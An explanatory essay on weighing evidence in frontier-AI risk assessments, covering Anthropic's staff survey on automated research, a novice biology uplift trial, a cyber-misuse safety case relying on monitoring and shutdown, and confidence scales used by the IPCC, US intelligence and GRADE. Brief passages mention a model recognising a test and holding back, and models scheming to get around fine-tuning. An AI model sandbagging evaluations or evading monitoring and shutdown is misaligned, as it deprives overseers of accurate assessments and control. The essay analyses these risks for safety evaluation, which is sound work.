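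Anthropic didn't have months of public experience to draw on when it decided to release the model, and it won't have them for the next model either. A survey whose lowest option is "under 50%" gives the same result whether staff consider a model almost incapable of the job or nearly ready for it. If that result is always read as "very low", the method will reach the correct conclusion about every safe model but miss the first dangerous one, so one correct conclusion about Opus 4.6 is no evidence that it works.

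When the model came out, thezvi agreed in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic could release it under the existing safeguards, but was alarmed that the company had used a staff survey to rule out the higher threshold. He added that every other developer's system was worse.

Anthropic had also limited how much depended on the survey. With the previous model, it had promised that any frontier model with greater capabilities would get a sabotage report meeting the standard for the higher threshold, whether or not the model had crossed it. Anthropic says it did this to avoid relying on such difficult and subjective assessments. If the staff were wrong about Opus 4.6, the report still covered the danger of the model acting against its developers, but not the danger of people gaining too much power from very fast research.

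### What Anthropic used for later models

METR expected Anthropic to correct the February report in response to the review by disclosing that one respondent hadn't directly answered and restoring the word "modest". Neither correction affects the 50% problem, so the updated review still finds the evidence inadequate. METR recommended better survey questions, a larger sample, and indicators that might give earlier warning, such as improvements in algorithmic efficiency and spending on various inputs to AI research.

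Anthropic repeated the survey with 18 participants for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, but changed the threshold. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on the model's system card, a model now crosses the threshold if it can either replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The second criterion covers the possibility that METR said the February argument had missed. The model again saturated the tests of research tasks, and Anthropic concluded that it hadn't crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

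The new threshold also distinguishes researchers' productivity from the pace of progress. Even if researchers get about four times as much done, progress doesn't double, because extra work brings diminishing returns. So the median respondent in February, who reported a productivity gain of 100%, was not reporting that research at Anthropic moved twice as fast.

The LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* (2026) describes how, by August, Anthropic was comparing the growth of its models' measured capabilities with that doubling threshold. Growth had sped up, but not enough to meet Anthropic's definition. Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D "low", though with noticeably less conviction than before, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Unlike the February survey, a measured growth rate can show how close a model is to the threshold,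 but it rests on its own premise that progress on benchmarks reflects progress in research.

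## A trial of AI help for laboratory novices: reporting one unreplicated study

A randomised trial of what people achieve with a model is usually better evidence than a survey of what staff believe it can do, such as Anthropic's. But when only a few participants succeed, a trial's results can also be consistent with a wide range of effects.

Large language models (LLMs) outscore experts on many written tests of biology. Some people fear that LLMs could also help beginners do laboratory work they couldn't manage alone, and so bring biological weapons within reach of more people. Researchers call such help "uplift". *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift, which the nonprofit Active Site ran with low-risk materials in the summer of 2025.

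### Four successes against five

The trial had 153 participants with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. A statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet but not AI tools, and 77 to a group that could use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Each participant worked alone, in four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

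Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three "core" tasks as the primary outcome. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The p-value was 0.759, above the researchers' significance threshold of 0.05. It is the probability that the AI group would do at least this well compared with the other group if AI made no difference.

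### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

A trial can miss a real effect because too few people took part or, as here, because too few succeeded. Its statistical power is the probability that it gives a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. (The odds are successes divided by failures. At rates this low, doubling the odds nearly doubles the success rate.)

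Power determines how much a reader can learn from a non-significant result. Let N be "AI has no effect" and α the significance threshold. Then

P(N | not significant) = (1 − α) × P(N) / [(1 − α) × P(N) + (1 − power) × (1 − P(N))]

Suppose a reader starts with even odds, the threshold is 5%, and the power is 20%. Her probability of no effect becomes

0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5) ≈ 54%

The trial has moved her from 50% to 54%. With 90% power, the same verdict would have moved her to 90%.

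The next table applies this to the novice trial, again starting from even odds between no effect and the effect named in each row. The last column uses the number of people who succeeded in each group. Given nine successes in total, a split of four with AI and five without is about 2.4 times as likely if AI has no effect as if it doubles the odds of success.

| Possible effect of AI | Power | P(no effect), knowing only "not significant" | P(no effect), knowing the counts |
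|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the odds of success | 36% | 60% | 70% |
| Triples the odds of success | 73% | 78% | 86% |

A report should always give the counts, because they are more informative than the verdict. Here they give an approximate 95% interval for the difference between the groups that runs from 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the AI group. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of about 22 points, which is far outside that interval. But the planned effect expressed as a ratio was 40.4 / 18.8 ≈ 2.1, which is inside the interval for the risk ratio. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI did not enable large numbers of novices to complete these tasks, but weak evidence on whether it multiplied a small number of successes. The ratio may be more relevant to the real danger, because success there would presumably be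 rare even without AI.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain summary of the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could change the result. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher success rate, at 7.8%.

### Planned and post-hoc analyses

An analysis is planned if the researchers fixed it before they could compare the groups, and post hoc if they chose it afterwards. Someone who tries many analyses after seeing the data may find one that makes noise look like a pattern. Hong and colleagues changed some of their plans, for example by lowering the success threshold for one task and switching to a statistical test better suited to small counts. But they made both changes before they learned who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen them to favour either group.

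The study's best-known estimate is post hoc. Because so few people had finished the tasks, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the results of all five together. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and its starting assumptions are right.) For the core tasks, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

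The planned estimate of 0.79 would mean that AI slightly hindered people, whereas the model's estimate would mean that it helped. Both estimates come from the same participants, and both intervals include 1. The model's estimate is more precise because the model uses the tasks that more people completed to inform its estimates for the others. This adds the premise that AI's effects on the different tasks are related. Alternative models gave similar pooled estimates, which is reassuring, but the researchers fitted all of them after the fact.

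The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps into which the researchers divided the tasks. These results overlap, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so they are weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be.

On the core task that most people managed, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was significant (p = 0.025). The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. The researchers write in their discussion that AI "did improve" performance on it, which may be true but is firmer than the evidence supports. The significant difference in success rates came from a supporting analysis, and the researchers made no adjustment for testing four tasks separately. Even if AI had no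 effect on any of the tasks, four independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time.

### When a single study finds an effect

If the trial had found a significant benefit, a reader would have needed the matching formula for positive results. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, argued that the probability that a finding is true depends on the study's power and bias, and on how many of the relationships that a field investigates are real. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, gives the simplest version for one unbiased study. If R is the odds that the effect exists before the study, the odds after a significant result are

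R × power / α

With even odds and 20% power, a significant result multiplies the odds by 0.20 / 0.05 = 4, raising the probability that the effect is real from 50% to 80%. If R is only 0.1, the odds rise to 0.4 and the probability to 29%. So in a field that tests unlikely hypotheses with small studies, most significant findings are false. A non-significant result at 20% power is weaker evidence, multiplying the odds of no effect by only about 1.2.

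Bias limits how likely a positive finding is to be true, and adding participants can't raise that limit. Let u be the share of would-be negative results that researchers report as positive anyway, for instance because they kept changing the analysis. Even in a study so large that sampling error disappears, the probability that a positive finding is true can't exceed R / (R + u), which is 50% if R and u are both 0.1. A larger study doesn't change u, just as a million test runs provided no evidence for the premises of the network test.

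Critics have mainly challenged the inputs. Pauker objects that the conclusion depends on assuming that most hypotheses were improbable to start with. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree that more claims are false than many people suspect, but find the proof partly circular. In their view, once the formula includes bias, no study can provide more than modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answers that the findings in his examples range from a 0.1% to an 85% chance of being true. He adds that even without bias, most findings from studies that are neither randomised nor large would probably stay below 50%. The arithmetic is still sound, but the claim that most published findings are false holds only for fields where the assumed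 odds and bias are realistic.

Another objection is that the formula sorts hypotheses into true and false, whereas *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* examines what happens when effects can be any size. This matters for the novice trial because hardly anyone would expect the effect of AI to be exactly zero. It is more useful to report how large the effect might be, and an interval does that better than either formula.

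### What a second study would add

Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, accept Ioannidis's main claim but show that replication makes a finding much more credible. Each independent, unbiased study with a significant result multiplies the odds that the finding is true. In the long-shot example, a second success at 20% power raises the probability from 29% to 62%. Non-significant results from low-powered studies are much less informative. Two at 20% power raise the probability that there is no effect from 50% to only about 59%, while two at 90% power would raise it to 99%.

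Many findings don't replicate. Moonesinghe and colleagues cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links studied three or more times, only six (under 4%) replicated consistently.

Such a rate is weak evidence about the novice trial. Geneticists were testing large numbers of possible links, most of which were probably absent, and the survey started from positive findings. The trial tested one preregistered hypothesis that experts considered likely. Its main result was negative, and counting how many positive findings failed to replicate can't show how often a negative one would recur.

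AI models also change between studies. If a second trial uses newer models and finds a benefit, this could mean either that the first trial missed an effect or that the models have improved. To tell the two apart, the second trial would need one group using the 2025 models and another using the new ones. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors says that adding another model is straightforward once a team has recruited its participants, and recommends running such trials about every six months.

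A second trial would also need more successes. If 6.6% of people again finish without AI, the trial would need about 440 participants per group, by a standard calculation, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The first trial had 153 participants in total and cost $1.9 million, though most of the cost was fixed. Hong and colleagues suggest giving participants more time and running larger pilot studies to find out in advance how many people will succeed.

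### Premises the trial could not test

The trial checked some of its premises. For example, four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. But anyone who uses the result to judge the danger today relies on further premises about models, people and tasks.

The trial used models from mid-2025. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task began with a choice that required only a computer. The trial recorded 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but according to the notebooks, only 29 had used an approach that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41%, rather than 21%. Much of the failure may therefore have come from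 bad advice rather than a lack of hands-on skill, and the reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but an increase in novices' success has not yet been measured.

The participants had four hours of training in using LLMs, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. METR warns that such a trial may underestimate what people could achieve once they learn to use the models well. However, participants who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could test this. The trial also provides no direct evidence about trained biologists, who may be better at spotting wrong answers.

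The tasks stand in for something that nobody could ethically test. The researchers made success easier by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting the work into separate tasks, but harder by banning outside help and stopping after eight weeks. Hong and colleagues caution that the result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Results can also vary greatly with the choice of task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites another study in which novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but on tasks done entirely on a computer.

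Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records and 47 specialists in biosecurity or virology about the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. That fivefold uplift raised their median only to 0.7%, so they evidently saw novices' laboratory skill as just one part of the risk.

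### How others reported the trial

Most accounts included the caveat about the models' age but left out the one about the small number of successes. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported "no significant uplift" and gave the counts of four and five. It also said that better models had since appeared and that a follow-up trial was due later in 2026. But it gave no interval and didn't mention the trial's low statistical power, so a reader could easily take the result as evidence that the models didn't help.

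*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise mentions the mid-2025 models and the modest gains in intermediate progress, but its summary of the result omits how few people finished. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the trial in a table of similar studies. The table describes a pilot with ten participants as "underpowered" but doesn't apply the word to this trial, although Hong and colleagues do. The trial had low power despite its 153 participants because only nine of them succeeded.

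Parry and colleagues call the trial's results "ground truth". That is fair for judging forecasts of this trial, but not for judging beliefs about novices in general. Five successes in 76 without AI are consistent with a true success rate of about 3% to 14%, so the median forecast of 12% may have been right. The median forecast of 27% for the AI group was almost certainly too high, because that group's interval is about 2% to 13%.

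Active Site, which ran the trial, also dropped a caveat. Its summary includes wide confidence intervals as a caution and gives a best estimate of the uplift between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range comes from the post-hoc model, but Active Site presents it next to the planned result without saying so and omits the planned interval, 0.24 to 2.62.

Developers can make the same mistake with their own studies. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared how well two AI models helped novices write a plan. Given the small sample and an outlier, the company writes, "we can only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift". But a small sample with an outlier supports only a weaker conclusion. Both groups also used a model, so comparing them can't show how much either model helps beyond what the internet provides.

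### Reporting the trial in one paragraph

A careful report of this trial could read:

In the planned main analysis of a randomised trial in mid-2025, 4 of 77 novices with AI models and the internet completed a core set of laboratory tasks, compared with 5 of 76 with the internet alone (risk ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). This result makes a gain of more than about 7 percentage points unlikely, but nine successes are too few to distinguish no effect from a doubling of the success rate. In a post-hoc model, AI multiplied success on a typical task by an estimated 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). No one has yet reported results from a repeat of the trial. A second trial could show that these models gave little help only if its interval excluded a doubling, which would require several hundred people per group or tasks that more people can finish. To show that newer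 models help more, it would have to test them alongside the old ones. The results do not cover models released after August 2025, trained biologists, or the steps towards a weapon that the trial left out.

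## A cyber-misuse safety case: adding up doubts about seven components

Even if each premise of an evaluation is probably true, it can be doubtful that all of them are. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated this effect for a small part of a safety case. To be 95% confident in a claim that rests on seven components, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each.

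They started from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), a template that developers can adapt to show that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It is an inability argument, meaning that the system is supposed to be safe because it can't do the harm. The main claim is that the system wouldn't help attackers with conventional cyberattacks and poses no risk of novel ones. The developer supports the first part with test results. Nobody can test for kinds of attack that haven't been thought of, so for the second part the developer relies on noticing such attacks after release and taking the system offline.

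Inability arguments suit only models that aren't yet dangerous. Anthropic's cyber tests could no longer support such an argument for Claude Opus 4.6 because the model had saturated them. For more dangerous systems, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests arguing that the safeguards work or that the system won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Those arguments also have many components, so doubts about them add up in the same way.

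### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced it in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). A case consists of claims, the evidence for them, and the arguments that connect the two. Side-claims state the conditions under which an argument works, so they are premises the developer has written down.

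Barrett and colleagues filled in the part about novel attacks with invented details. The claim there is that the company needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take its AI system offline. Seven components support it, each with an invented level of confidence:

| Component | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 60% |
| Side-claim: the evidence about monitoring is reliable | 80% |
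| The company updates its safety case within five days of detection | 90% |
| Side-claim: the evidence about updating is reliable | 90% |
| The company takes the system offline within one day of the safety case failing | 80% |
| Side-claim: the shutdown tests represent real conditions | 70% |
| Side-claim: the three activities follow each other without delay | 80% |

A defeater is a specific reason the argument might fail. It can contradict a claim, cast doubt on the evidence, or break the inference from the evidence to the claim. Past attacks that went unnoticed for many weeks cast doubt on the evidence about monitoring. Signs that executives would come under pressure to keep the system running break an inference, because a successful shutdown drill is then weak evidence that they would shut the system down in a real emergency.

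In Assurance 2.0, the developer builds a logically valid argument, then searches for defeaters and resolves them, and only after that estimates probabilities. To resolve a defeater, the developer has to refute it, change the system or the argument, or show that the remaining risk is negligible. Until then, the affected claim and every claim above it count as unsupported.

Developers want their own systems to pass, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders also look for defeaters, explicitly aiming to find flaws. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system, which found that the system could launch by accident. Someone involved said this was partly because the reviewers were not strongly biased towards confirming that the system was safe.

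### Two ways to combine the components

The product method multiplies the seven confidences, which gives about 17% with the invented figures. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts about the components and subtracts the total from one, where each doubt is one minus the confidence in that component. With the same figures, the doubts add up to 150%, so this method gives minus 50%, which counts as zero.

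Barrett and colleagues then asked what confidence p each component would need for a total of 95%:

Product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.27%

Sum of doubts: 1 − 7 × (1 − p) = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.29%

The two methods nearly agree because, with doubts this small, two components would rarely fail at once. But 99.3% is very hard to justify. A company would need about 420 successful drills in a row to show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that its shutdown procedure fails less than 0.7% of the time, and it would still be assuming that drills resemble emergencies. The fragment is also only a small part of the whole case, and a case with 50 components would need about 99.9% confidence in each.

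At more ordinary levels of confidence, the methods diverge. If each of the seven components has 90%, the results are

Product: 0.9⁷ ≈ 48%

Sum of doubts: 1 − 7 × 0.1 = 30%

### When premises fail together

Only the product assumes that the components are independent, although Barrett and colleagues write that both methods do. The sum of doubts gives the lowest possible confidence under any dependence, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. With 90% confidence in each of the seven components, overall confidence falls to 30% if no two ever fail together, because the seven 10% chances of failure add up to 70%. If all seven fail together or not at all, overall confidence is 90%. It can't be higher than the confidence in the weakest component, because the argument needs every component.

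If each of the seven premises has a 90% probability of holding, the probability that all seven hold is between 30% and 90%, and it is 48% if the premises are independent. An evaluator who doesn't know how her premises are related should report the range.

Premises often share a cause of failure. If a model recognises a test and holds back, the premise about its effort and the premise about its behaviour in use both fail. In the cyber case, Barrett and colleagues note that the same team and budget may serve both monitoring and shutdown. Suppose each has a 90% chance of working overall, there is an 8% chance of a budget cut that disables both, and they otherwise fail independently. Then the probability that both work is about 88%, compared with 81% if they were fully independent. But if the budget is fixed and money for monitoring comes out of the money for shutdown, strengthening one weakens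 the other, and the probability that both work could be as low as 80%.

A shared cause therefore raises confidence in an argument that needs both premises. It lowers confidence when one premise is a backup for the other, as with the separate safety arguments for the Large Hadron Collider. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from software testing. Testers compare a program's output with a "test oracle", which determines the right answer, and engineers derive both the program and the oracle from the same specification. A mistake in the specification can make both wrong, and the faulty program may then pass its tests. With the probabilities Bloomfield and Rushby made up for illustration, the program and the oracle are both wrong about 0.54% of the time, six times as often as if their errors were independent.

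### Why a weak argument doesn't mean a high risk

A claim can be true even if the argument for it fails, so 30% confidence in the argument doesn't mean a 70% chance of harm. Suppose monitoring takes two days to detect an attack, the update takes three and the shutdown takes one. The component stating that detection happens within a day is false, but the system is offline after six days, so the seven-day claim is true. Even if the shutdown took a month, harm would occur only if someone used the system for a damaging new attack in the meantime.

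Bloomfield and Rushby use the law of total probability to get from confidence to risk, as Ord and colleagues did for the collider. With 30% confidence that the argument is sound and a 0.1% risk of harm if it is, the total risk is about 0.7% if an unsound argument would mean a 1% risk, and about 14% if it would mean a 20% risk.

A developer can claim that its system poses no cyber risk, or that the probability of damage above a stated sum is no more than a stated percentage. The second claim is weaker, so it is easier to support. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer it when the aim is to establish a probability, because the developer must then argue for that number within the case.

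### Language models as a panel of experts

Some components follow directly from the evidence, but others are forecasts, such as whether executives would switch off a system that earns money. For these, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They had no access to human experts, so they used a panel of 50 copies of OpenAI's model GPT-4o-mini, prompted with 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel went through up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average weighted towards the copies whose estimates had changed least between rounds.

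The panel estimated how likely each of eight defeaters from the original template was to be valid. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. When Barrett and colleagues ran the procedure ten times, the estimates for each defeater had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points.

This shows that the numbers are reproducible, but they could still be wrong. The 50 copies have the same training and so probably the same blind spots. Adding copies doesn't remove an error they all share, just as extra runs of the network test don't. In addition, the panel's only low estimate was a language model's view of how likely language models are to scheme. There is no evidence that the model was biased here, but repeating the question wouldn't reveal a bias.

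Barrett and colleagues tested the panel's accuracy on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. They found it better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. This was despite the Metaculus forecasts being more recent, which should have given them an advantage. But calibration alone doesn't show that a panel can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40% of the events happened, a panel that answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone tell which events were more likely. Seven estimates between 62% and 73% could mean that the seven doubts are about equally serious, or that the model gives roughly two in three to any doubt that sounds plausible.

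Metaculus questions also get definite answers, whereas nobody has recorded how often defeaters like these turn out to be right. Barrett and colleagues call their results preliminary and expect that, for now, human experts would make the estimates, alone or with help from models.

### Objections to putting numbers on confidence

Safety engineers have long argued about whether to quantify confidence at all. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve techniques for NASA, including some that use belief and plausibility instead of a single probability. They found counterexamples to nine. In one, which Bloomfield and Rushby recount, a safety argument depended on a complete list of hazards. Cutting confidence in the list from 85% to 0.01% lowered the calculated confidence in the system's safety only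 from 89.5% to 86.4%. In another, two claims with confidence of 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger claim into ten, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that in Assurance 2.0, assessors would reject an argument with such a doubtful hazard list before calculating anything. Their method also multiplies by the confidence in the list, so the result would have fallen to 0.009%. They consider the averaging example contrived, because each smaller piece of evidence would justify less confidence than the whole.

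These replies address the counterexamples but not Graydon and Holloway's main objection, which is that proponents usually illustrate a technique with an example that gives a plausible result instead of testing it by experiment or against historical cases. Graydon and Holloway want such tests done before anyone relies on these numbers to put a critical system into service. Bloomfield and Rushby offer more worked examples but no test of this kind. One of the few experiments that Graydon and Holloway found suggests that the inputs are unreliable too. When students judged the same conclusion twice from the same premises, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1 category on a five-category scale.

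According to Barrett and colleagues, 13 of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) had negative views of quantitative methods, and only one had a positive view. The same work describes the alternative of reporting how many defeaters the developer has resolved, such as six out of eight. But a count gives trivial and fatal doubts equal weight. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to look rigorous. It proposes recording the reasoning, assumptions and severity for each defeater. This is especially useful when a developer dismisses one, because reviewers can check why.

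The product and the sum of doubts also penalise thoroughness. Each premise with any doubt attached lowers the total, so a developer can raise its figure by leaving premises out. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use and instead choose a formula according to how the claims are related. Three claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence give 55% by the sum of doubts, but 99.7% if each removes doubts about the conclusion independently of the others. How the claims are related is therefore another premise that someone has to check. For the seven-day claim, Bloomfield and Rushby consider the product correct, because the estimate for each stage already assumes that the earlier stages succeeded.

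They argue that numbers can make it easier to find weak points, compare arguments and see where more work would help. Barrett and colleagues likewise conclude that the method is useful for comparisons and "what if" calculations, but not for producing a trustworthy overall figure.

### Which doubt to investigate first

Barrett and colleagues propose dealing first with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, and then with those that would force the largest changes if they held up. They rank the rest by a score:

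(probability that the defeater holds up + impact) / effort

Impact is the gain in overall confidence if the developer refutes the defeater, and effort is a judgement on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer can also give each of the three inputs a weight. In their example, with all weights set to 1, refuting the doubt about undetected attacks would raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%, and refuting the doubt about executives under pressure would raise it to 20%:

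Undetected attacks: (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38

Executives under pressure: (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85

The developer should therefore look into undetected attacks first. But impact hardly affects these scores. If refuting the doubt about undetected attacks did not raise overall confidence at all, that doubt would still score 1.25 and come first. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the weights matter and recommend a sensitivity analysis. The score also treats defeaters as independent, although one test may settle two of them.

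A simpler guide, from the product method, is that confirming the weakest component raises the total most, because confirming a component divides the total by the developer's earlier confidence in it. In the invented example, confirming that monitoring works would raise the total from 17% to 29%, but confirming one of the 90% components would raise it only to 19%. The check may also show that the component is false, which the developer would want to know before release. If all seven components start at 90%, confirming one raises the total from 48% to 53%, and confirming six raises it only to 90%.

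## Climate, intelligence and medical reports: stating confidence separately from likelihood

Barrett and colleagues turned every doubt about the cyber safety case into a percentage and combined the percentages into one figure. Climate scientists, intelligence analysts and medical reviewers usually estimate how likely or how large something is, and then separately grade the evidence behind the estimate in words. An evaluator who did this with the network test would report a 1% chance of harm per attack and add that she had low confidence in the figure. She wouldn't have to invent a probability that her premises were true. But her readers would have to work out what "low confidence" implies about the 1%, and experiments suggest that many would get it wrong.

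### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its 2010 guidance note gives authors one scale for likelihood (the probability of an outcome) and another for confidence (how well the evidence supports a finding).

To assign confidence, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and increases with more evidence and agreement. No formula converts the two ratings into a confidence level, so authors must use their judgment.

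The likelihood terms have fixed numerical ranges. US intelligence analysts have a similar scale, in a directive called ICD 203, but the same word often stands for different numbers:

| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest term | "virtually certain", 99–100% | "almost certain", 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Middle term | "about as likely as not", 33–66% | "roughly even chance", 45–55% |
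| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Lowest term | "exceptionally unlikely", 0–1% | "almost no chance", 1–5% |

IPCC authors should give a likelihood only if they can determine a probability, from statistics or expert judgement. If they know the direction of a change but not its size, they give only a confidence level. If they understand the process too poorly even for that, they rate only the evidence and the agreement. A likelihood without a confidence level normally implies that confidence is high or very high.

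In its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, the IPCC estimated how much the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Its best estimate was 3°C, with a "very likely" range between 2°C (high confidence) and 5°C (medium confidence). "Very likely" means that the true value has at least a 90% probability of being in the range. The confidence levels mean that the evidence against values below 2°C is better than the evidence against values above 5°C. Without them, both ends of the range would look equally well supported.

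An AI evaluator could also give each end of an ability estimate its own confidence level. If she suspects that a model held back, her test supports the lower end well but the upper end poorly. But the IPCC has no rule for converting a confidence level into a probability, so a reader who wants the overall chance of warming above 5°C has to decide how much to add for "medium confidence".

### Likelihood and confidence in US intelligence

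ICD 203, which sets the analytic standards for the US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to state how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. It forbids them from stating both in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two.

Published assessments usually explain three levels of confidence. High confidence generally means good information from several sources. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but not well enough corroborated. Low confidence means the information is fragmentary, poorly corroborated or from questionable sources.

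When the evidence is weak, the IPCC's guidance is to withhold a likelihood, but analysts following ICD 203 still give one and state their low confidence next to it. The directive's likelihood scale runs only from 1% to 99%, so it has no term for risks as small as those in the collider debate.

In 2021, US intelligence agencies published a summary of their views on the origin of COVID-19. Four of them, along with the National Intelligence Council, assessed "with low confidence" that the first human infection was "most likely" caused by natural exposure to an infected animal. One agency assessed with moderate confidence that it was most likely caused by a laboratory incident.

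"Most likely", which isn't on the ICD 203 scale, ranks the explanations without giving a probability. With only two explanations, it would fit anything from 51% to 99%. "Low confidence" describes the evidence for the ranking. These agencies still rank natural exposure first, but a reader could easily take "low confidence" to mean that it is improbable, because the summary puts both judgements in one sentence, contrary to ICD 203. The summary also gives no way to combine four low-confidence judgements with one moderate-confidence judgement for the other explanation.

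### GRADE in medicine

Medical reviewers and guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of evidence about an effect as high, moderate, low or very low. High certainty means that the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. Low certainty means that the true effect may be substantially different from the estimate, and very low certainty means that it probably is.

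GRADE has the most explicit rule of the three systems. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons:

- The studies have a risk of bias.
- Their results are inconsistent.
- The evidence is indirect, for example because the studies involved different people or outcomes from those in question.
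- The estimate is imprecise.
- Studies with unwelcome results may have gone unpublished.

They can raise it if, for instance, the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

In June 2020, the medical journal *The Lancet* produced an infographic about protection against COVID-19. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted it for experiments in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*. Their version gave the chance of infection or transmission as 16% without eye protection and 5.5% with it. *The Lancet* had rated the certainty of this evidence as low.

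The two percentages imply that eye protection cuts the risk by about two thirds. A 2020 review of studies from earlier coronavirus outbreaks found nearly the same ratio, 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.56, according to *Effect of Wearing Glasses on Risk of Infection With SARS-CoV-2*. Applied to a 16% risk without eye protection, that interval gives a risk of about 3% to 9% with it, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But none of the studies was randomised, and people who protect their eyes may take other precautions. The low rating reflects this problem, which the interval doesn't account for. A later trial, the first randomised trial of wearing glasses in public, was inconclusive but gave some indication that glasses may protect people.

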